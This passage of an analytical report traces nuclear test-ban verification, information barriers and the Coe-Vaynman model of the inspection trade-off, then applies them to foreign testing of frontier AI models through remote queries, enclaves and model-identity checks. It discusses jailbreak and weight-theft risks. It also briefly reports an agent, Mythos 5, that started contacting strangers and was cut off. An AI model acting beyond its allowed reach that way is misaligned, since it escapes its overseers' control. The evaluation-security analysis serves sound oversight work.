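The calculation uses the fact that explosions in the same rock look alike once distance and time are both divided by the cube root of the yield. The American formula also assumes that the shock wave's radius grows with time to the power of 0.475. Together these give

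R = a × W^0.175 × t^0.475

where R is the radius, W the yield, t the time since the explosion, and a a constant estimated from earlier tests. Solving for W shows that the yield depends on nearly the sixth power of the radius, so a small mistake about distance becomes a large one about yield. An error of one metre in the position of the cable can change the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons, according to van der Vink and Paine. The useful data also arrive in about two thousandths of a second, while the shock wave is between 11 and 24 metres from the bomb.

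### What the measurement could reveal

The visitors needed one number, but getting it brought them close to a great deal of secret information. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, identified three risks for a host that let foreigners use this method regularly:

- An explosion gives off an electromagnetic pulse, which the cable and recorder tend to pick up. A detailed analysis of the pulse would reveal how the bomb was designed and how well it worked.
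- The visitors have to examine the outside of the canister that holds the bomb, because its shape affects the reading. For some new types of weapon, this could give away part of the design.
- Foreign staff would be on the site for ten weeks or so before each test and could watch the preparations.

The first risk had a technical solution. American engineers had designed the CORRTEX recorder not to measure the sensitive signals, and Lamb noted that the United States could insist on the same design for Soviet equipment used in Nevada. The host could also require visitors to enclose their recorders in metal that blocks electromagnetic signals. Controlling the other two risks depended on rules about what visitors could look at and where they could go.

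The choice of method helped protect information about the bomb's design. Scientists can also estimate a bomb's yield by analysing its radioactive debris, but this can require some knowledge of the design and can reveal more about it, so governments did not usually consider it for checking treaties.

Even so, both sides had to accept foreign personnel at their test sites, which would have been unthinkable a few years earlier. In the summer of 1988 the United States had 34 technicians at the Soviet site, and Soviet scientists had been at the Nevada site during three other American tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*.

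### The results and the treaty

The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. CORRTEX measured its yield at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, which embarrassed the method's inventors. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that Soviet seismic stations, using the kind of method the Americans had dismissed, had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit. American officials said the test had complied with the treaty.

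The second explosion took place on 14 September at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. In a statement that day, the American government said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and did not intrude on secrets (Reagan Library, 1988). In 1990 the US Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with new rules for checking compliance, and it came into force that December.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the work at the two test sites with making ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine are more sceptical, arguing that seismic methods would have been about as accurate as CORRTEX if the two sides had exchanged data on past tests and put seismic stations in the Soviet Union. They also quote a former Pentagon official who said that some of his colleagues, who opposed a complete test ban, liked CORRTEX because of its limits.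 It works only when the host announces a test and lets visitors lower a cable into the ground near the bomb, so it cannot detect secret tests under such a ban.

Both accounts can be right. The experiment gave the Reagan administration the on-site measurement it had demanded, which removed its main stated objection to the treaty. But that objection came largely from a faulty American correction and from American politics. The experiment is stronger evidence that access is possible than that CORRTEX was needed, since two hostile governments let each other's weapons scientists measure a live bomb without revealing its design.

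### The Trilateral Initiative

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, later became Russia's minister for atomic energy. In 1996 he helped launch the Trilateral Initiative with the American energy secretary and the head of the IAEA. Both countries had plutonium and uranium left over from weapons they no longer wanted. The aim was to let the agency confirm that this material would never go back into bombs, even while some of it was still in secret weapon parts.

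The IAEA's inspectors come from many countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons. Showing them a warhead component could have violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others build a bomb. The agency therefore accepted from the start that its inspectors could not see everything.

The three parties considered options ranging from inspecting only material that no longer held any secrets to following each warhead from the moment it came off its missile. They chose to accept secret objects for inspection without trying to prove that these were warheads or warhead parts. Proving that would have required comparing the objects with a template of a real warhead, which was a much greater security risk.

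They first looked for an instrument that could measure an object freely without being able to pick up anything secret, but found none, so they decided to take sensitive measurements and hide the results behind what they called an information barrier.

### How an information barrier works

The parties agreed on three properties, or attributes, that an object had to have. It had to contain plutonium. It also had to have at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, which is true of the plutonium in Russian and American weapons. Finally, its plutonium had to weigh more than a minimum agreed for each facility. A check would go roughly like this:

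1. The host puts a sealed container into the measuring system.
2. Detectors record the gamma rays and neutrons coming from the object. The full readings would be secret, because they could help someone work out the design.
3. A computer behind the barrier calculates the three attributes and compares each with its limit, which is not secret.
4. The inspectors see only whether the object has passed or failed.

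If the minimum weight is well below the true weight, inspectors learn from a pass only that the object is heavier than a figure they already knew. But the barrier would fail if they could choose the limit themselves and repeat the test. They could start in the middle of the possible range and halve the range with each test, and after ten tests they would know the weight to within about a thousandth of the original range. So the parties have to fix both the limits and the number of tests in advance.

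The host might also worry that the inspectors have hidden a recorder in the machine, and the inspectors might worry that the host has rigged it to pass everything. The inspectors can't look at the raw readings from a real component, so they have to check the machine with unclassified samples, which may be quite unlike the objects it will later measure.

A pass also doesn't prove that the plutonium had ever been in a warhead, because any lump of weapons-grade plutonium above the minimum weight would pass. This was acceptable for material leaving the weapons programme, since the agency mainly needed to know that real weapons-grade plutonium was going in.

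After this check, the containers would go to a plant that converted the contents into ordinary material for reactor fuel. Monitors around the plant would track everything entering and leaving, and the agency would measure the output by its normal methods. Once a year, inspectors would go inside under managed access, rules that let the host hide what inspectors do not need to see. They would look for hidden stocks of components and unofficial ways in or out.

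### Why nobody used it

By November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on a model contract with the agency. They had also largely settled how inspections would begin at two storage sites, Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in South Carolina. In its final report, in 2002, the working group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent the agency from conducting such inspections.

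But new governments had come to power in both countries. President George W. Bush's administration did not support the international disarmament programme that included the initiative, and Vladimir Putin's was less keen than its predecessor. A separate plutonium agreement, negotiated without the agency, had also taken much of the political attention. In 2002 the two countries declared the initiative complete. Shea, who ran the agency's side throughout, later wrote in a conference abstract that the new administrations had decided to "call it a success, and walk away". It was left to each country to make its own agreement with the agency, and neither did.

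Shea had spent six years on the project, so he had reason to blame politics rather than the design. He acknowledges that significant practical issues remained. For instance, the conversion plants would have had to follow building plans that both sides approved, and nobody had discussed specific plans. Scientists kept working on the measuring device and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model contract could still serve as the basis for a real one.

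### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why arrangements like these are so unusual. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually both be better off agreeing to stop. Inspections could remove each side's fear that the other will cheat, so that fear alone doesn't seem to explain why they rarely agree.

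They argue that inspections reveal too much beyond what inspectors need to check. A deal has to be transparent enough for the inspecting country to catch cheating, but secure enough that what its inspectors learn doesn't help it win a war or an arms race. If secrets lie close to whatever the inspectors have to check, there may be no level of inspection that meets both requirements.

In the model, an inspecting country bargains with a host that could secretly arm. The host chooses whether to let inspectors in, and the two countries' dealings continue period after period. These are the quantities, with simpler symbols than in the original:

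- δ is how much each country values the next period compared with this one. Each period is worth 1, so the whole future is worth 1/(1 − δ).
- k is what the host pays to try to arm for one period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- τ is the chance that inspectors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- A(τ) and B(τ) are what the inspecting country and the host would get from a conflict while the host is open to inspection. As τ rises, A(τ) may rise and B(τ) may fall.
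- N is what the host would get from a conflict once it had armed, and C is what it would get if it shut the inspectors out and the deal collapsed.
- S is what the two countries save together by avoiding conflict, which is 1/(1 − δ) − A(τ) − B(τ).

When inspections help the inspecting country enough to make conflict tempting, a deal is possible if and only if two conditions hold. The first is the transparency requirement:

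δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ[N − B(τ)] − k

The right side is what the host can expect to gain by cheating in secret. The left side is the most it can expect to lose, because it forfeits its reward for keeping the deal if inspectors catch it or its new weapons become known. Better inspection raises the left side.

The second condition is the security requirement:

1 + δA(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

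Each country compares keeping the deal with openly breaking it. The inspecting country could use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own arms. The host could expel the inspectors and start arming. If these two options together are worth more than the total future value of peace, no division of the benefits can keep both countries in the deal. Better inspection raises A(τ), which makes the deal harder to sustain.

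### An example with invented numbers

Suppose δ is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10. The host has a 20% chance of arming successfully in each period (λ = 0.2), and each attempt lowers its payoff by 0.4. With no inspections, a conflict would give the inspecting country 5.5 and the host 4, and the remaining 0.5 would be lost. The host would get 8 if it armed first, but would be back at 4 if it expelled the inspectors.

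Inspections move some of the military advantage from the host to the inspecting country. Call the amount s × τ, so s measures how much secret information comes out along with the evidence about cheating. The first condition becomes

0.09 + 0.36τ ≥ 0.32 + 0.18sτ

and the second becomes

9.87 + 0.9sτ ≤ 10

All of these numbers are made up, and the table shows what they imply for three values of s.

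| Secrets exposed (s) | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Highest detection rate that is safe for the host | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.15 | 69% | 96% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 80% | 36% | No |

When inspections reveal no secrets, the inspectors can be as thorough as they like. In the last row, the inspecting country needs to catch at least 80% of attempts, but a detection rate above 36% exposes the host too much. More trust in the inspectors' skill wouldn't help, because the problem is what else they would see. An information barrier is meant to limit that exposure without reducing the detection rate, and one that cut s from 0.4 to 0.15 would make a deal possible.

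### Evidence for the trade-off

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. The disputed sites were mainly Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service responsible for both concealing weapons and protecting him. Saddam had good reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons to hide, because the United States was trying to overthrow him at the time and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

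A host may also want to hide its weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how small its stocks had become, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did agree to limit battleships in those years, because spies and newspapers could count such large ships without permission.

The trade-off between inspection and security eased during negotiations over the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. It later proposed monitoring a single Soviet production site with a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership decided that inspections would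 embarrass its generals more than they would weaken its defences.

### Making inspections safer for the host

Managed access is another way to limit what inspectors see. In 1984 American officials disagreed about inspections under a planned ban on chemical weapons. The Defense Department's leadership wanted open access to all military and government sites, according to documents that Coe and Vaynman cite in their appendix. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that the Soviet Union could then enter a secret American site unrelated to chemical weapons simply by making a complaint.

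Under a compromise in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but the host may cover equipment, put away papers, switch off computers and restrict which samples the inspectors analyse. If the host blocks their view of something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is obeying the convention. No member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so it is hard to say how well the compromise would work in a real dispute.

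A host can also ask a neutral body to inspect and report only whether the host is keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides have to trust that body. The host may fear that the other side's spies have joined it, as happened in Iraq, and the other side may fear that the body will keep quiet about cheating.

### Why a workable design may not be enough

The Trilateral Initiative fits this theory less well. In the model, the two sides always reach a deal if inspections expose nothing useful. The working group thought it had nearly designed such inspections, yet both governments lost interest. The most likely reason is that the model assumes a host that would otherwise arm and a rival that fears it. Neither the United States nor Russia seriously feared that the other would rebuild its arsenal from surplus plutonium, so both had little to gain from inspections, even safe ones.

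Van der Vink and Paine's history of the test ban supports the same conclusion. The Reagan administration could have had adequate measurements years earlier if it had wanted the treaty. Coe and Vaynman reply to such arguments that domestic opponents of arms control are powerful mainly because thorough inspections are usually too dangerous to accept. This is plausible for missiles in the early 1980s, but much less so for seismic stations, which record ground vibrations and reveal almost nothing about a bomb's design.

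A change of government can help or hinder foreign inspections. The 1988 experiment became possible after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow, and the Trilateral Initiative ended after new presidents took office in both countries. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty caused by political change can help rivals reach agreements, according to the book's New Books Network page. The Trilateral Initiative suggests that an arrangement negotiated under one government remains at risk under the next until inspections have begun.

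## How outsiders can test a model without being able to copy it

The Trilateral Initiative's designers wanted inspectors to check a warhead part without learning its design. Similarly, a government that lets foreigners test an AI model wants them to find out what the model can do without being able to copy or rebuild it. Several arrangements lower that risk, but most also limit what the tester can learn.

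### The RUSI framework

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. It draws on three online workshops held in late 2025 and on 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, government and elsewhere. Google supported the project.

The framework covers private testers of closed models and leaves out government regulators, so it needs some adjustment for foreign evaluators. Many of its controls are contract clauses, which would deter a foreign government less than a small company. A government tester could also pass what it learns to its country's intelligence services.

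The framework's central matrix rates how much each of eight kinds of access would help an attacker, for risks such as theft of the model. A rating is high if the access would be a main route for an attack, medium if it would clearly help, and low if it would help only indirectly. The ratings are presented as indicative and draw on expert judgement, published research and known incidents. They don't measure how much damage an attack would do, so two "high" ratings can involve very different levels of harm.

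Permission to change a model's internals received the worst overall rating. Permission to read them is also rated high for theft risk, because a tester who can read the weights may be able to steal them. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, was then shared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Ordinary queries were among the least risky kinds of access. This is their row of the matrix, with some of the controls that the framework suggests for each risk:

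| Risk | Rating | What could happen | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | The tester trains a copy on the model's answers | Review session logs, limit queries, screen staff |
| Reconstruction of the developer's methods | Low | Systematic probing maps the model's abilities | Review patterns in the queries |
| Manipulation of the model | Not applicable | Queries do not change the model | None |
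| Jailbreaks | High | The tester finds ways past the safeguards | Limit the testing period, agree how to report flaws |
| Use for real attacks | Medium | A jailbreak or dangerous finding spreads | Vet testers, set a deadline for reporting dangerous abilities |
| Accidental exposure | Low | The tester reveals a weakness by mistake | Train staff, require notice of incidents |
| Stolen logins | Medium | An outsider uses the tester's account | Require hardware security keys, watch for unusual use |
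| Access that outlasts the test | Medium | Someone keeps extracting information | Make logins expire automatically |

People who test safeguards are supposed to find jailbreaks, so the high rating for jailbreaks is less alarming than it looks, and the controls deal with what happens to the findings afterwards.

Theft is harder to deal with. The host could read the session logs to catch a tester who was collecting answers to train a copy, but it would then also see the test questions, which testers want to keep secret.

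### Remote queries

In the simplest arrangement, the model stays on the developer's computers and the tester sends it questions over the internet. British evaluators have tested closed American frontier models this way since 2024. The developer can cut the connection at any time, but it has to trust the tester not to misuse the answers. The tester also has to trust the developer not to keep the questions.

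Mass querying is a danger to the host. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used it to copy abilities from OpenAI's models. Limiting the number of queries slows such copying, but it also slows honest testing. The American hacking test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 could have needed up to 40,000 calls to the model.

Testers usually rely on promises for protection. Google has long used contracts and systems that keep no logs, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). An outsider can't easily check whether a company has kept such a promise, and questions can also leak by accident. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues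 that existing arrangements protect the evaluator's secrets particularly poorly.

### Testing on the host's premises

The host could instead invite the testers into its own building. Hurel and colleagues do not describe such visits, but several of their controls would suit them, including security screening, access that varies by clearance, and computers from which nobody can export files. The visitors would work on the host's machines and leave with only the notes the host had approved.

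This would let the host offer deeper access, such as to the model's internal computations, with less risk of losing the weights. The host would still have to trust the people it lets in, because a good engineer can remember how a model is built even though nobody can memorise billions of weights. It would probably rely on vetting by the visitors' own government, as the Americans relied on British vetting of Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

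The testers would have to trust the host even more than with remote queries. The host owns the computers, the network and perhaps ceiling cameras, so the testers should assume it can see every question they ask. They would also have to leave most of their colleagues and some of their tools at home. But the host's security staff could watch the tests as they ran and cut off an agent that started contacting strangers, as Mythos 5 did in July 2026.

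No foreign government is publicly known to have tested a frontier model in this way. Trask and colleagues write that developers tend to give access to the weights of frontier models only to evaluators they have close relationships with, such as their own employees. The closest precedent is still the American and Soviet measurements of nuclear bombs in 1988.

### Sealed computing environments

A secure enclave is a computing environment in which the chip encrypts everything held in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. In a test inside an enclave, the developer never sees the questions and the tester never sees the weights. It works roughly like this:

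1. One side rents a machine with suitable chips and starts the agreed software on it.
2. The chip produces a signed statement of exactly which software is running. It signs with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the software with the version it agreed to.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
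5. Both sides approve the code that will handle them.
6. The machine runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down. The key to its memory disappears.

Neither side has to trust the other with its secrets, but both have to trust that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't work together to break the seal. They also have to be sure that the code inside won't leak anything. This is harder to check when each side wants to keep part of its code private, so the private parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere.

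In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with staff from the British institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. The computing took only 71 seconds, and preparing and approving the test took the rest. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this pilot did not protect anyone's real secrets.

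In a pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions on weapons, hacking and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. A foreign government body therefore tested an American company's closed model without showing the company its questions. But the model was small and already on sale, so this was not pre-deployment access.

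Trask and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the 2026 pilot. Some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite in a form that outsiders could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. The enclave was meant to keep Google from looking inside, but the model ran on Google's own cloud, and the testers relied on Google's services to verify the signed statement about the software. Running the model on an independent company's cloud would have been more convincing.

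The enclave in the 2024 pilot had a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many chips working together. The team behind the pilot warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal secrets about the model. The technology may also have security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, in a sealed system that used the same families of AMD and Nvidia technology as the pilot.

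The sealed environment works well for tests that use a fixed list of questions. Red teaming is harder, because testers change their approach from minute to minute and may need new code approved each time. Hacking tests that need internet access conflict with the rule that nothing is supposed to leave the environment. The host also gives up monitoring. In the 2026 pilot, Google could not see the questions or the answers, so it could not have noticed a tester collecting answers to train a copy.

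A foreign government has another reason for caution, because Intel, AMD, Nvidia and the cloud providers in both pilots are all American companies. If the US government also controlled the developer, a foreign tester would have to believe that Washington could not or would not pressure these companies. This worry is fairly remote when the developer is private. The US government's own testers may also adopt the technology, as NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

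### Releasing only agreed results

The host can also let only a summary leave the enclave, such as a score or a pass-or-fail result. The information barrier for warhead parts worked on the same principle. The tester would get no transcripts, so it couldn't train a copy on the answers or take away instructions for making a weapon. Both sides would have to trust the software that calculates the summary and, as with the warhead barrier, limit the number of tests.

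A tester who sees only a score, such as 23%, is at a serious disadvantage because they can't tell a weak model from a broken test. In the 2024 joint exercises, testers found faults in their own set-ups by reading the model's full transcripts. A reasonable compromise would be to let testers read full transcripts for harmless practice questions but see only the scores for sensitive ones.

No foreign test of a frontier model is publicly known to have followed a strict summary-only rule. The design in *Double Blind Evals* allows for such a rule, but in the AVERI test the institute's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves.

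### Whether the tested model is the real one

The host might also hand over a weaker model than the one it uses. A government might do this to hide its strength, and none of the arrangements above would stop it. Evaluators can also receive a weaker model without any intent to deceive them, as with the early version of o1 that struggled to use its tools. Testing an earlier version to save time, as the AI Security Institute has considered, makes it even harder to know whether the results apply to the final model.

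The easiest check is to compare the two models' answers. But a provider can use filters and settings to change a model's behavior without changing its weights, and *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that outside observation generally can't establish what is running. *CertClaim* (2026) finds that existing tests either wrongly flag honest providers who have changed a permitted setting or fail to detect a model derived from the one the provider claims to offer. It proposes listing the permitted settings in advance and checking whether any of them explains all the evidence. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), a trusted auditor holds secret test material and looks only at the summaries of a model's reasoning that users see.

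A stronger method is to repeat part of the model's work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider records the numbers that pass between sections of the model each time it answers. The checker picks one section, recalculates it in a sealed environment and compares the results with the recorded numbers. A substituted model would produce different numbers. The provider has to keep a great many records for this to work.

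The most direct method uses a hash, a short code that is calculated from the weights and changes if any weight does. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the enclave publishes the hash of the model it tested. Users of the public service later receive signed proof that their answers came from a model with the same hash. The Gemini pilot did not include this second step, so it did not show that Google's customers were using the weights AVERI and Singapore had tested.

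Even this would not cover tests of a helpful-only model, the ones evaluators most want to run, because that model is trained differently from the released one and their hashes can never match. A tester can still run the same tasks on the public model after launch. If the public model, despite its refusals, solves hacking tasks that the supposedly unrestricted version failed, the tester should suspect that it was given a worse model. This check needs no new technology, but it works only for models that the host eventually releases.

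In September, Ansari reviewed the maturity of such methods in *Beyond Training* (2026). He rated signed proof of which model is running as "near-term", meaning the parts exist but need perhaps two or three more years of work. He found no documentation of sealed model services at Anthropic or OpenAI, and concluded that none of the 20 mechanisms he examined was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly his own judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed on five.

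Even a perfect proof would cover only the machines that produce it. The host could run on its public service the same model it had submitted for testing, and keep a stronger one in another building. Foreign testers would need spies, or records of how the host uses its computers, to discover the stronger model.

### The dispute over query-only audits

Stephen Casper and others argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit requires more than querying the model. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the argument, testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their choice of inputs reflects their own assumptions. They may also misjudge why a model gave an answer because they know too little about its design. Casper and his co-authors therefore wanted auditors to see the model's internals and information from outside the model, such as how the developer trained it.

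Later researchers mostly agree that deeper access gives better results, but they treat access as a matter of degree. Hurel and colleagues adopt three levels of access from a 2026 paper by Jacob Charnock and others. The middle level adds fine-tuning and the probabilities behind the model's answers, among other things, which can help testers draw out abilities and find weaknesses. Full access to the internals probably gives the most accurate picture of risk, but it also creates the greatest danger of theft. In another 2026 paper, Miles Brundage and others found no agreement on the minimum access an audit needs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "sufficient access", including to internals where appropriate, but doesn't define the phrase.

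Query access can provide much better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is harmless. If a tester gets a model to break into a network through ordinary queries, the finding is valid however little the tester knows about the model's internals. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model is harmless, because the tester may have prompted it badly.

British testers found serious flaws in 2025 and, as far as the companies' accounts show, did not have the models' weights. Their work suggests that evaluators can get much of the benefit of access with far less than the weights.

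Sealed environments could in principle ease the dispute, because a tester's approved program could examine the model's internals and send out only its conclusions. In the 2026 pilot, testers only sent questions and read answers, so they had more secrecy than ordinary remote testers but saw no more of the model.

### What a score gives away

Under all of these arrangements, the tester still sees the evaluation results, because the test is run to get them. Hurel and colleagues note that evaluation results reveal a developer's "capability landscape and development trajectory", and they see a medium risk that this could help someone reconstruct the developer's methods. A host government may consider the results the most important thing to keep secret.

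Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra had been a secret government model when it solved Zero Energy, the hardest British hacking test. The British would have learned roughly what kinds of network the host government could attack and how cheaply, but nothing about the model's weights. They could then have strengthened their own networks, making the model less useful against them. A series of such tests would also have shown how fast the host was improving.

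Vaguer results would help the host a little, because "better than an expert" reveals less than a list of solved tasks with times and costs. But the British would still have known that the model had this capability, and a foreign government needs to know at least that much to protect its hospitals.

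## Whether a government would open its own developer's models

A government that owned or directed its own frontier developer would probably let a close ally test a model it planned to sell abroad, and would almost certainly stop a rival from testing one it kept secret. The situations in between are harder to judge. Neither the US nor Britain has a nationalized developer, and it is unclear whether China does, so most of the evidence comes from proposals for state-run AI, recent American steps towards closer control, and the nuclear cases.

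### Allies as partners in a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He thought the laboratories could stay privately owned and might work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with their core researchers at a secure site under constant monitoring.

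Aschenbrenner wanted allies inside the project. He suggested a pact like the Quebec Agreement of 1943 that would include Britain because of DeepMind; Japan and South Korea because of their place in the chip supply chain; and NATO countries because of their industry. The allies would add resources and provide "helpful checks and balances". He did not discuss outside testers. Partners might expect to examine the models, but the Quebec Agreement is a discouraging example. It required case-by-case approval for exchanging information about large plants, and Congress overrode it within three years.

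Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that, as of 21 May 2026, the laboratories had not merged and no such coalition existed. He calls this verdict provisional because some of the forecasts run to 2028 or later.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, proposes much firmer rights for allies. The project would have nine founding members: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the votes. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Britain could not block a deployment alone, but any four of the eight allies could.

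The draft treaty requires that models be "extensively tested and evaluated" but does not specify who must test them. A group of allies could still refuse to approve a launch until their own institutes had tested the model, which would put them in a much stronger position than Britain is in today. Countries outside the project would get only paid access to the models it chose to offer. Forethought describes the proposal as speculative and expects many of the details to be wrong.

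*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes a US-led partnership with allies to train frontier models. Under its proposals, countries without certified regulation of frontier AI could not import advanced chips. But certifying a country's rules does not require testing its models, so a government could be certified without giving foreign evaluators access to an unreleased model.

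### Checks inside a national project

A national project could instead rely on its own inspectors. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes an expert board that could legally forbid the training of a new model, an internal audit team, and a separate team to estimate catastrophic risks. Reports of dangerous abilities would go to these bodies and to chosen officials in the executive branch. The paper's outline of the project's main features mentions other countries as adversaries to track and as partners in developing standards for verifying future agreements.

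Internal inspectors may not be enough. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competing companies each employ people with the skill and motive to expose malpractice at the others. A single project would remove most of these rivals. A government could write checks and balances into the project, but it could also cancel them later, and no competitor would benefit if it did. Forethought lists external oversight as one remedy but does not mention foreign testers. An allied institute would be a natural choice, since it has the skill and does not work for the project's owner.

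Forethought's tentative view is that centralizing Western development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

### Control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke, in *Soft Nationalization*, doubt that the US government will take over the developers. The companies behind the leading laboratories are worth trillions of dollars, have built their plans around AI, and would fight a takeover in court and in Congress. Cheng and Katzke instead expect officials to gain influence step by step through 13 kinds of policy lever, including limits on who may be a customer, controls on research, security rules and government shareholdings. The state acquires a company in only one of their three scenarios, and that company is a biotech start-up whose AI can design viruses.

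A commenter on the essay objected that the legal and financial obstacles to government ownership would stop mattering if the government feared superintelligence enough. The reply was that control over national security uses might give officials most of what they wanted without ownership. This seems right for the next few years, because the US cut off foreign users in June 2026 without owning any shares in Anthropic.

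The extent of state control also matters a good deal for foreign evaluators. If the state controls only the military uses, the company keeps its own reasons to let the British test its commercial models, though the government can still object. If officials also decide who may use any new model, the developer is in effect nationalized. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. Cheng and Katzke left for later research what forms international cooperation would take, including whether the US would lead an alliance like NATO.

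### What *AI 2027* imagines for the British institute

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, describes how a government could shut allied testers out. In it, the American company OpenBrain has promised to share models with the British institute before deployment. But OpenBrain counts only external deployment, and it keeps its best models for its own research. The British government therefore learns nothing about them, although the company has technically kept its promise.

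The White House later gives America's closest intelligence allies limited access to isolated copies of one model, to build goodwill in case of a conflict. The company soon has a much better one. When a newspaper reveals this, the allies are furious that the US has given them only obsolete models, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause.

OpenBrain does let outside evaluators test Agent-3-mini, which is cheaper and weaker than the company's most capable model, a week before its public release. One evaluator trains it further on biological data and finds that it could help amateurs design a weapon.

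The scenario is a story, so it isn't evidence that any of this will happen, but it does show a gap in pre-deployment access. A state project might use a model for years without releasing it, and an agreement that applies "before release" would then never take effect. The European Union's powers have a similar gap because they depend on a model reaching the European market.

An agreement could avoid this by tying tests to something other than release. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests three triggers for reports inside a national project: a fixed interval such as every three months, a set increase in the effective computing power behind the model, and the model showing any ability on an agreed list. The same triggers would work for an ally's tests. A host could still hide a model by not declaring it, but that would break the agreement rather than exploit its wording.

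### The White House and its own testers

In 2026 the US government tightened its control over both its own model testers and the developers. In April, within days of his arrival, the White House asked the new director of CAISI, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

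In May CAISI announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI, as it already did with OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House had the announcement taken down while officials finished the June executive order on testing. CAISI kept evaluating models inside the government, so the removal does not show that the agreements ended.

After the president signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while they implemented it. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold models back from the British. A White House memo on national security, published the same week as the order, named security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out.

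The ban on publishing cannot have been complete, because in July the centre published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and (with the British) Kimi K3. The White House may have wanted silence only about American models, or it may have made exceptions. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre's safety reports had stopped, and by November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to Head Topics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a copy of an Associated Press story.

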